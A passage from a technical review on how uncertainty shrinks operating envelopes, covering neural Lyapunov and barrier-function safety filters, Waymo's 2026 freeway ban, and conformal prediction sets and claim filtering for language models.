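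This gain depends on the failures being predictable. The classifier needed a million simulated starts for training and still missed some bad cases, since inference was wrong in 101 of the remaining 107 failures. If most failures had come from errors in the filter's scores, separating out the states with unreliable inference would have recovered little.

### Regions of attraction

Some controllers must return a system to a resting point, such as a pole balanced upright, as well as keep it away from failure. The *region of attraction* is the set of states from which the controller eventually does this. The usual proof needs a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and always falling as the system moves. If it falls at every state where its value is below some level c, and those states form a closed-off region around the resting point, a system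 that starts in the region stays there and settles at the resting point. The certified region is the largest such set for which a verifier can prove that the function falls.

Neural networks can serve as both the controller and the Lyapunov function. Earlier methods trained them inside a fixed box of states, which limited the region they could certify. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) let the box grow during training to include every state that successful runs pass through. They also sampled training states from both sides of the region's estimated boundary.

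For a pole on a moving cart, the best earlier method succeeded in only one of five attempts, certifying a region with a volume of 0.93. Li and colleagues succeeded in all five, with an average volume of 306, about 330 times as large. Part of this increase comes from better controllers and part from less restrictive certification, but the comparison does not separate them.

Li and colleagues produced the proofs with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, which they extended to handle rates of change. It took about 4 seconds for systems with two quantities, while an older general-purpose solver took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. The proof for the cart and pole, which has four quantities, took 21 hours. They could not prove the full result for three flying machines with six quantities, because the condition multiplies uncertain quantities together and linear bounds on such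 products are loose. A search found no counterexamples, which supports the result but does not prove it.

For a three-dimensional quadrotor model with twelve state variables, the search found states where the Lyapunov function did not decrease. Even so, more than a million simulated flights from the estimated region all returned to equilibrium. The quadrotor therefore has no formally certified region, but an operator who accepted sampling as evidence could still operate in a large region.

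In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) first certified a pendulum's controller inside its training box. Without retraining, they then verified successive rings of states outside the box until a proof failed. With the best type of network, the certified area rose from 132 to 821 on average. About 84% of the final area had been missing only because verification had stopped at the edge of the box.

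The choice of Lyapunov function can matter as much as the verifier. In a path-tracking task with neural controllers, Ledesma Martin and Pauli certified an average area of 24 using that type of network as the Lyapunov function and 56 using a quadratic function. If a function's level sets fit the true safe region badly, even a perfect verifier would leave much of that region uncertified.

Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, separated the two losses on an oscillator with two variables and no neural controller, where the true region of attraction is known. An exact algebraic proof certified 95% of the region. Replacing the proof with a statistical test, while keeping the same Lyapunov function, lowered the share by 12 percentage points to 83%. Using a simpler function with the same test lowered it by another 46 points to 37%. The statistical test can handle much larger systems, up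 to 500 variables in their experiments, but its guarantee holds only if the sampling has explored the worst states well enough.

### Averages and simulators

Lin and Bansal's guarantee limits the share of unsafe states in the certified set as a whole, but not in any particular part of it. At 99.974% assurance, up to 26 states in 100,000 may be unsafe. If they all lie in a region that makes up 0.1% of the set, then 26% of that region is unsafe, and a vehicle that often operates there will fail far more often than would be expected from the certificate.

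Such clustering is plausible, because in the three-vehicle problem retraining changed the boundary most where the third vehicle was between the other two. Lin and Bansal suspect that this situation is harder for the network to learn. The formula holds for any way of sampling the set, so an operator who knows how often each situation occurs can sample accordingly. The certificate then applies only while the mix of situations stays the same. Hu's guarantee has a similar limit, because it covers only encounters with the one simulated person used in the tests. A person with a different strategy could produce a different failure rate.

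The guarantee also assumes that the simulator is accurate. Millions of simulated runs can make ε very small, but if the real vehicle brakes more slowly than the simulated one, every run contains the same error, a problem the Crossflow meters also had.

Operators can cover some of this error with a further margin. Givens and colleagues trained networks to underestimate scores by up to a chosen amount m, and proved that a network that fully meets this training target remains safe if the model of the system's motion is off by no more than a corresponding amount. They then tested the networks with a faster pursuing aircraft and a slower evading one than the networks assumed. With m = 0.05, the collision rate stayed steady until the speeds were off by about 5%, then rose. With m = 0, performance worsened almost as quickly as with DeepReach.

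The protection reduced accuracy roughly in proportion to m because the network labelled more safe states unsafe. To choose m, the operator needs to measure the real system and estimate how far the simulator differs from it.

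## Run-time safety filters: how uncertainty becomes slower, more cautious motion

Offline certification identifies the states from which a controller can stay safe. While the machine is running, a *safety filter* keeps it in those states. The filter checks each action that the main controller proposes, passes it on if it is provably safe, and otherwise substitutes the closest action that is. It has to allow for errors in sensors, brakes and predictions, which it does mostly by making a moving machine slow down or keep farther from obstacles.

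### Barrier functions

Many filters use a *control barrier function* h, a score that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, present it as the counterpart of a Lyapunov function, for staying within a region instead of settling at a point. The filter accepts an action only if

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so the system never crosses.

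For a robot that drives towards a wall and can change speed instantly, h can be the distance d to the wall. Then h falls at the robot's speed v, and the condition becomes v ≤ αd. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may move at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, and up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away.

Now suppose that the wheels can slip, so that the true speed may exceed the commanded speed by up to w. The robust form of the condition adds this error to the requirement:

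rate of change of h, as commanded ≥ −αh + w.

The robot's speed limit becomes v ≤ αd − w. With w = 1 metre per second, the limit at 10 metres drops from 5 to 4 metres per second, and at 2 metres it reaches zero. The robot can no longer use the last 2 metres before the wall, even when the wheels grip perfectly. An error of 0.5 metres in measuring the distance would make another half metre unusable.

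A larger α restores some of this space. With α = 2 the robot could approach to within 0.5 metres, but it could also drive at 19 metres per second when 10 metres away, which is reasonable only if it has exceptionally strong brakes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for industrial systems in which one such parameter sets how aggressively the filter intervenes. The filter's guarantee holds as long as disturbances stay within the assumed bounds.

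Because real brakes have limits, the error term can require more braking than the car can deliver. For a car that brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared, h can again be the distance left over after a full stop, here d − v²/12. When h reaches zero, the ordinary condition requires full braking. If a wet road can reduce braking by up to 2 metres per second squared, the robust condition requires 8 at that point, but the car has only 6. Filters usually find their action by solving a small optimisation problem. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that this problem may have no solution when safety requirements conflict with actuator limits. The filter's designer can remove the conflict by counting only on the braking that is certain, 4 metres per second squared, and using h = d − v²/8. The car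 then has to start braking earlier or drive more slowly.

### How allowances add up

Suppose the car can see 60 metres of clear road and must be able to stop within it. It travels for 0.5 seconds before the brakes take hold, and its estimate of the distance to an obstacle may be wrong by e. With assured braking a, its speed has to satisfy

v²/(2a) + 0.5v + e ≤ 60.

For a = 6 and e = 0, multiplying the inequality by 12 gives v² + 6v ≤ 720, so the top speed is −3 + √729 = 24 metres per second. The table shows this case with allowances added.

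| Assured braking (m/s²) | Reaction time (s) | Position error (m) | Top speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 24.0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 10 | 21.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 10 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 10 | 16.4 |

Together, the three allowances reduce the car's speed by almost a third, although none of them alone would reduce it by more than a sixth. On a dry road with an accurate position estimate, a car that is travelling at 18.1 metres per second and reacts in half a second stops in about 36 metres, leaving 24 of its 60 metres unused.

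The sum assumes that the weakest braking and the largest position error occur together. They may well do so, because heavy rain both lengthens braking distance and degrades sensors. If the errors were independent, they would rarely coincide, and an operator who accepts a small risk could justify a smaller total.

The car can regain speed by measuring its grip on the road, which would let it use a = 6 when the road is dry, or by looking further ahead. To drive at 24 metres per second with a = 4 and e = 10, it needs 72 + 12 + 10 = 94 metres of clear road.

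### Planning inside a tube

Barrier functions become harder to find as the state includes more quantities. A *predictive safety filter* does not need one because it plans ahead. At every step, it uses a model of the system to search for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one, that respects all limits, and that ends in a region where the system can stay safe indefinitely. It carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

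Since the model has errors, the filter surrounds the planned path with a *tube* containing every state the system might reach. The whole tube has to fit within the limits, so the path must stay at least as far from each limit as the predicted spread of the error at that moment. Engineers call this constraint tightening.

For example, a delivery robot drives along a corridor with 0.8 metres of free space on each side of the centre line, and it can drift up to 0.1 metres off its path at each step. If nothing corrects this drift, the tube extends 1 metre to each side after ten steps, and no ten-step plan fits. Planners therefore often add a simple feedback controller that steers back towards the path. If the controller halves the existing deviation at every step, the total stays below 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2 metres, and the planned path can go up to 0.6 metres to either side of the centre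 line. The controller needs some steering capacity in reserve, so the filter must also tighten the limits on planned actions.

The width of the tube depends on how well the filter estimates its model's errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, a filter for models learned from data. Five neural networks each predict the next state and the random noise around it. Where data is scarce, their predictions differ, so UPSi accepts only plans for which most of the predicted variance (at least 70% or 90%, depending on the task) comes from noise rather than from these differences. The region that passes this test begins around the data from a known safe controller and is meant to grow as the system collects more data.

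The study tested UPSi while controllers learned three simulated tasks by trial and error: swinging up a pendulum, moving a cart without dropping the pole balanced on it, and raising a drone without tilting it more than 10 degrees. The comparison included XMPSC, an earlier filter that also uses learned networks but does not exclude regions where they are unreliable, and two learning methods with no filter. Over eight runs of each method, UPSi led to fewer constraint violations than XMPSC, especially on the cart and the drone. Controllers trained with UPSi performed the tasks about as well as all the others.

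| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps without a valid plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Steps without a valid plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Actions altered after training, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Actions altered after training, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Computing time per step, UPSi | 0.04–0.1 s | 0.3–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

The ranges cover the eight runs. UPSi changed nearly all of the drone's actions without a visible loss in performance, because it makes the smallest change that satisfies the constraints. How often a filter intervenes is therefore a poor measure of how much its margin reduces performance.

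The tested version of UPSi lacks the formal guarantee. Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified the calculation of the tube, left out the corrective feedback, and used a tube for the drone that covers only 40% of the predicted distribution. They chose such settings by searching for what worked, and they chose the simpler tube partly because a more conservative one could limit exploration. When UPSi finds no valid plan, it follows the rest of the last one, and if that runs out, it allows the learner's own action. The results are evidence of fewer violations in these simulations, but they don't set an upper limit on violations elsewhere.

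Computing time would also matter outside a simulator. UPSi can make up to 25 decisions per second for the pendulum, but a real drone cannot wait 10 seconds for each one. In the stopping-distance example, an extra half second of computing lowered the top speed from 18.1 to 16.4 metres per second. A filter that calculates its margin more carefully can therefore lose part of the benefit because it takes longer to respond.

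### The frozen robot

Sometimes the predicted error grows until no action counts as safe. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this *freezing robot problem* in 2010, in work on robots moving through crowds.

Suppose that a robot meets a person walking towards it along the middle of a corridor 4 metres wide. The person takes up 0.3 metres on each side of the centre line, and the robot needs a gap of 0.8 metres to pass. If the person's sideways position becomes uncertain by a further 0.3 metres for each second of prediction, the gap that is sure to be free after t seconds is

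2 − 0.3 − 0.3t metres.

This falls below 0.8 metres after 3 seconds, so the robot cannot plan to pass a person it will meet later than that. After about 5.7 seconds the person could be anywhere across the corridor, including where the robot is now, so even standing still no longer counts as safe.

With one person, the robot can wait, because its prediction becomes more precise as the person approaches. Waiting helps less in a crowd, because somebody else is always a few seconds away and their path is still uncertain. Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of each individual would not solve this. If the robot assumes that people will walk on as though it were not there, a dense enough crowd leaves no sufficient gap, even when the robot knows everyone's path exactly.

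People usually make room for a robot, so Trautman and Krause proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people jointly, so that the robot can plan on each adjusting to the other. This reopens many safe paths, but safety then depends on the model of cooperation being accurate, and someone looking at a phone may not step aside.

A robot can also learn during the encounter, watching a person to rule out some of their possible paths and free up space. Hu's simulated car completed far more of its trials this way.

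A robot can get stuck even when there is no uncertainty. If its goal lies behind a long wall, a filter that makes only the smallest correction to each movement will let the robot slide along the wall to the point nearest the goal and hold it there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with cases in which the filtered system circles forever. Smaller error margins would not free this robot, which needs a planner that can move it away from the goal for a while.

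### Waymo's freeway restriction

All these methods need some estimate of error. Without one, a regulator can still reduce the operating envelope by excluding a whole category of situations, as California did when it banned Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three of the cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November 2026, and that another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280 the next day.

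On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, which also affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Service on city streets continued, with more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

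An earlier, narrower correction had failed. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars for a software update after its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times, according to Miller (2026), in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July, but the cars kept entering work zones.

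The ban is broader than the known failures, which involved closures and police operations. The cars lost access to all freeways, including stretches with neither. A narrower rule could have kept them away only from closed stretches, but it would have required reliable information about where the closures were, and the cars had just shown that they could not always recognise one. A freeway ban is easier to apply because a map shows which roads are freeways.

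Waymo's overall safety record is much better than the ban might suggest. The company reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. In an independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study covering about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

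Waymo could have a serious problem at work zones despite these averages, because work zones make up a small part of all driving. Its figures also end in June, before the cars returned to freeways, and passengers could take freeway trips only from November 2025 until the pause in May. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT quoted by Sataua, cautioned that the software and vehicles change constantly, so many of the recorded miles may be poor evidence about the current system. Waymo said, however, that the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries. If freeway passengers switch to human drivers, and Waymo's advantage also holds on freeways, the ban could increase injuries overall.

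Waymo has since recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). As of 28 November, Waymo had patched the police-signal defect but had no final fix for the freeway defect, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026).

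Before reopening the freeways, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no timeline. If "reliably" meant failing at fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 representative encounters without a failure to show this at 95% confidence. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which could supply such encounters. However, each substantial change to the software would weaken the evidence from earlier ones.

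## Conformal prediction: how a coverage guarantee produces larger answer sets

A system that answers questions can allow for uncertainty by giving several possible answers instead of one. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that determines how many to give so that the set contains the right answer in at least a chosen share of cases, called the *coverage*. The extra answers are the error margin, and each one makes the set less useful to whoever has to act on it.

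### From scores to sets

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and a *calibration set* of n examples with known answers, which the model has not seen in training. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the procedure, which has three steps:

1. Score each calibration example by how badly the model did on the right answer. A common score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to that answer.
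2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the allowed error rate, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. For a new case, return every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a model chooses among four diagnoses, and its scores on nine calibration patients are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85. For a new patient, it gives diagnoses A, B, C and D probabilities of 50%, 28%, 16% and 6%, so their scores are 0.50, 0.72, 0.84 and 0.94.

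| Target coverage | Rank | Threshold | Diagnoses returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.60 | A |
| 90% | 9 | 0.85 | A, B, C |
| 95% | 10 | none | A, B, C, D |

The method works because the new patient is a tenth example. If the new case and the nine calibration examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the nine lowest. Exchangeability is the only requirement, so this holds for any model, good or bad.

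In the last row, the method needs a tenth score and has only nine, so it has to return every diagnosis. To avoid this, the rank must be no larger than n, which means that

n ≥ (1 − α)/α.

A 90% target therefore needs at least 9 calibration examples, a 99% target needs 99, and a 99.9% target needs 999.

These minimums are lower than the numbers of failure-free tests in earlier sections because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, so coverage with a particular set can be below the target. With nine examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the worst of the nine scores. True coverage falls below 90% if all nine come from the best-scoring 90% of cases, which has a probability of 0.9⁹, or 39%. If the threshold is still the worst score, an operator needs 29 examples to be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage, by the same calculation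 that gave 59 failure-free tests. Larger calibration sets reduce this variation, and with 1,000 examples, coverage will usually be within about two percentage points of 90%.

### Valid guarantees and useless sets

A system with no model can meet a 90% coverage guarantee by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. Coverage is therefore no evidence that the answers are useful, and set size is a better measure of usefulness.

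*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two open 7-billion-parameter language models, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 and the Arabic-centred Jais. They answered 2,816 English exam questions with four options each and 4,927 Arabic ones with four to six. Mariya recorded the probability each model gave to each option, then split the questions at random 100 times, each time using a quarter to correct the models' overconfidence, a quarter to set the threshold for including an option in the answer set, and half to test that threshold. Coverage came within 0.6 percentage points of the target in every setting, but the answer sets were large.

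| | Accuracy | Share of options in the average set, 80% coverage | 90% coverage | 95% coverage | Sets with every option, 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 46.3% | 62.7% | 74.0% | 24.6% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 62.7% | 77.9% | 87.7% | 39.6% |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 72.4% | 85.9% | 92.5% | 55.3% |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 76.9% | 89.0% | 94.9% | 66.6% |

Picking 90% of the options at random would also achieve 90% coverage, so Jais's Arabic sets, which contain 89.0% of the options, provide almost no information. Qwen's English sets are more informative but still contain about 2.5 of the four options. The less accurate the model, the larger its sets. The English and Arabic questions differ in subject, difficulty and number of options, so the gap in set size doesn't show an effect of language.

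Sets can become much larger when there are more possible answers. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Kotla and Kotla (2025) used Gemma-2B, a small model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, to predict the first token of the answer to reading-comprehension questions. They calibrated on 3,000 questions and tested on 2,000. Each token's score was its probability plus that of every more likely token. For a 90% target the threshold was 0.9847, so each set needed enough of the most likely tokens to reach a combined probability of about 98.5%.

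Coverage was 91.2%, but the average set held 847 tokens and the median set 612. The 100 most likely tokens typically had about 96% of the probability, and the next few percentage points were spread over hundreds of unlikely tokens.

Kotla and Kotla then removed some 200,000 tokens that could not continue ordinary text or had never received more than a negligible probability in a separate sample. This cut the average set to 142 tokens, with 90.8% coverage. Sharpening the probabilities, which raised those of likely tokens and lowered those of unlikely ones, cut the average further to 4.3 tokens, with 89.7% coverage. This last result is less reliable because they chose the amount of sharpening on the same data that set the threshold, which weakens the guarantee. A correctly calibrated threshold should also give about 90% coverage with any fixed score, but stronger sharpening lowered coverage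 to 72.3%, which suggests a fault in the calibration.

Improving the scores is the sounder way to shrink answer sets. In *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied systems that pick out the relevant passages of a document. They prompted a language model with several different sets of worked examples and averaged the resulting scores. This reduced the length of the retained text by up to about half compared with hand-written prompts, at the same coverage. Related methods remove doubtful claims from a model's answers.

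### Coverage on average and for each kind of case

Even with a 90% guarantee, coverage can be much lower for some kinds of case. In Mariya's study, Qwen's sets contained the right answer for only 78.3% of Arabic surgery questions and 81.2% of English microbiology questions, while coverage in other subjects reached 96%. The two low figures are rough because they come from only 128 and 74 questions. Coverage also varied with the size of the set. Sets with every option always contained the right answer, but sets with a single option were right only 86.7% of the time in English and 78.1% in Arabic. Someone who sees a single answer may well trust it more than the guarantee justifies.

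An operator can demand 90% coverage for each kind of case, but this usually requires larger sets. Suppose that 90% of cases are easy, with one answer that has a 95% chance of being right. The other 10% are hard, with ten answers at about 10% each. Listing one answer in easy cases and five in hard ones gives an overall coverage of

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%,

with an average of 1.4 answers. To reach 90% in the hard cases as well, the system has to list nine of the ten answers, and the average rises to 1.8. The overall guarantee allowed smaller sets because easy cases could make up for hard ones. The first answer in an easy case adds 95 points of coverage to that case, while each answer in a hard case adds only 10.

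Separate guarantees for each subject also divide the calibration data. If a quarter of the 74 microbiology questions are used for calibration, that gives 18 or 19 calibration questions. This is enough for a 90% guarantee, but a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. If there are too few, the system has to return every option for questions on that subject, even if it has many calibration questions on other subjects.

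Dividing cases more and more finely cannot produce a guarantee for each individual. Hullman and colleagues note that guaranteeing coverage for almost every specific input is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. They add that some applied papers wrongly describe ordinary conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. When a patient's set has 90% coverage, 90% of sets across the patient population contain the correct answer, but the share among patients with the same symptoms may be quite different.

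### When the cases change

The guarantee can fail when the system handles cases that differ from those in the calibration set. If hard cases in the last example rise from 10% to 40% of the total, overall coverage falls to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%, even though the model and threshold are unchanged.

The drop in coverage can also be small. When Kotla and Kotla took their settings from the question-answering data and applied them to Wikipedia passages, coverage fell from 89.7% to 88.4%, and the average set grew from 4.3 to 6.7 tokens. This is a mild test, though, because both sources are ordinary English prose.

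*Weighted* conformal prediction corrects for a known change in the mix of cases by giving more weight to calibration examples of the kinds that have become more common. With 90 easy and 10 hard calibration examples and a new mix of 60% easy and 40% hard, each easy example gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67 and each hard one gets 0.4/0.1 = 4. The threshold is then the score below which the required share of the total weight lies.

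This correction reduces the effective amount of data. A common measure of it is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, here

100² / (90 × 0.67² + 10 × 4²) ≈ 50.

The 100 weighted examples are equivalent to about 50 unweighted ones. The method must also treat the new case's unknown score as the worst possible, and a new hard case carries 4 of the total weight of 104, or 3.8%. For any target above about 96%, the system must therefore return every possible answer in hard cases, whereas 100 unweighted examples would be enough for a 99% target. Someone also has to estimate the new mix, and errors in that estimate weaken the guarantee. Weighting cannot help with a kind of case that is missing from the calibration set.

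*Adaptive* methods need no estimate of the change because they adjust the threshold after each result. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed one in 2021. It replaces the fixed error rate α with a working rate αₜ, which it updates after case t:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.005. Nine successes offset one miss, so over a long run the error rate settles near 10%.

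Three misses in a row take the working rate from 0.1 to −0.035. The system must then return every possible answer for at least the next eight cases. A smaller γ would avoid such swings but respond more slowly to a real change. The method also requires the correct answer soon after each case, which is realistic for tomorrow's electricity demand but often not for a medical diagnosis. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a run of uselessly large sets can offset a run of wrong ones.

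### People who choose from a set

Someone usually has to turn a set into one decision. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this in a randomised trial. Each of the 450 participants did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Within each task, a third of the participants had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The two kinds of set had about the same coverage, but the conformal sets were smaller, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

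In all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than those given three answers or no help, but not consistently faster. The accuracy gain was greatest when the set contained a single answer. In a follow-up on the emotion task, a less efficient version of the method raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 answers, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. The drop in accuracy is small relative to the statistical uncertainty, but it is in the expected direction.

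The model alone was right on 67.2% of the emotion questions, so people would have done better by always accepting its top answer. The same was true of the name task but not the photo task. Cresswell and colleagues withheld the model's probabilities, so the trial doesn't show whether sets help more than probabilities would. Hullman and colleagues argue that a set leaves out information a decision-maker may need. A doctor who sees only that a rash may be psoriasis or melanoma doesn't know how likely melanoma is, so the doctor can't weigh the danger of missing it against the burden of a referral.

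Participants in that trial could ignore the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether a system should allow this. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted distorted photos into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time. In one version people had to choose from the set, and in another they could also choose an answer outside it. The strict version gave higher accuracy at every competitive coverage level. In the freer version, people sometimes found the right answer when the set lacked it, but more often they chose a wrong answer when the set contained the right one.

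The strict version makes people get some cases wrong that they would have got right alone, and average accuracy doesn't show this harm. If the right answer is missing from 5% of sets, and people would have found it unaided in half of those cases, the system causes errors in 2.5% of all cases. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) estimated this harm for five classifiers on the same kind of photos. Every threshold that narrowed the choice caused some harm, and limiting it to 1% of cases ruled out the thresholds with the highest accuracy. The estimates assume that a person who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter one, which no experiment can fully confirm.

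Newer work drops the coverage target and sets the number of options by how well people perform. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people who played a game in which they fought a forest fire on a grid, putting out one burning square at a time. An AI agent rated each square from 0 to 1, and players could choose only squares rated close to the top one. With the best cut-off, about 0.1 below the top rating, their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people playing alone and 2.31% higher than the agent's. Both looser and tighter cut-offs did worse. These sets have no guaranteed coverage, so the result supports narrowing people's choices but doesn't show that a 90% or 95% guarantee would narrow them by the right amount.

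### Robots that ask for help

KnowNo, which researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses the size of a conformal set to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability, and the calibrated threshold determines which stay in the set. The robot carries out the step if only one remains, and asks the person to choose if several do, for instance because someone asked for "the bowl" and there are two on the counter. As long as the person picks the right step whenever the set contains it, the robot succeeds at least as often as the target coverage.

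The system is now less useful because it interrupts people for help, and these interruptions can increase quickly as required coverage rises. If Qwen had answered Mariya's medical questions only when its set held one option and otherwise asked for help, it would have handled 41.4% of the English questions alone at 80% coverage, 23.4% at 90% and 15.2% at 95%. On the Arabic questions, it would have handled 4.9% alone at 90% coverage.

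Tasks with many steps need higher coverage at each step. If each of ten steps has 90% coverage and errors are independent, all ten sets contain the right step about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Reaching 90% for the whole task takes about 99% coverage at each step, which means larger sets and more questions for the person. KnowNo avoids the independence assumption by calibrating on whole tasks and scoring each by its worst step. Each calibration example is then a complete task, and someone has to label the right action at every step.

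## Language models that withhold uncertain answers

A language model with low confidence in an answer can delete the doubtful claims or *abstain* (give no answer) instead of offering several alternatives. In both cases the operator sets a minimum confidence, and some true statements fall below it and are withheld.

### Deleting doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) extends conformal prediction to free text. The paper starts from the fact that a vaguer statement is compatible with more possibilities, so making an answer less specific has the same effect as adding options to an answer set. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true for any birthplace in the state, while "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm" is true for only one.

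One conformal method splits an answer into separate claims, scores each for how likely it is to be true, and deletes those that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, people check every claim in a calibration set of answers. An answer has no errors left once the threshold is above its highest-scoring false claim, so the method picks a threshold that achieves this for the required share of answers. With an 80% target, at least 80% of new answers should contain no false claims.

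Suppose an answer has ten claims. The eight true ones score 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.86, 0.80, 0.66, 0.52 and 0.31, and the two false ones score 0.74 and 0.40. Calibration gives a threshold of 0.60 for an 80% target and 0.85 for a 90% target.

| Threshold | Claims kept | False claims kept | True claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The lower threshold leaves one false claim in, so this answer is among the 20% in which the method may fail. The higher one removes the false claim along with half of the true ones. A threshold of 0.75 would have removed the false claim and kept one more true one, but nobody knows that in advance for a new answer. If no claim scores above the threshold, nothing is left and the model in effect abstains.

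### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 questions from each of three collections and checking the claims by hand. To score a claim, they had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained the claim. Only about 25% of GPT-4's unfiltered biographies were free of false claims. Raising this share to 80% required deleting about half of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, the filter removed his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept the outline of his career.

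The loss was smaller for questions from Google searches and for mathematics problems, where about three-quarters of the unfiltered answers were correct. All these results are rough. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split the 50 questions in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

As with answer sets, a single threshold can be too strict for some topics and too lenient for others. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) adjust the claim scores and set thresholds so that the guarantee holds for each of several groups of questions. The operator has to define these groups in advance.

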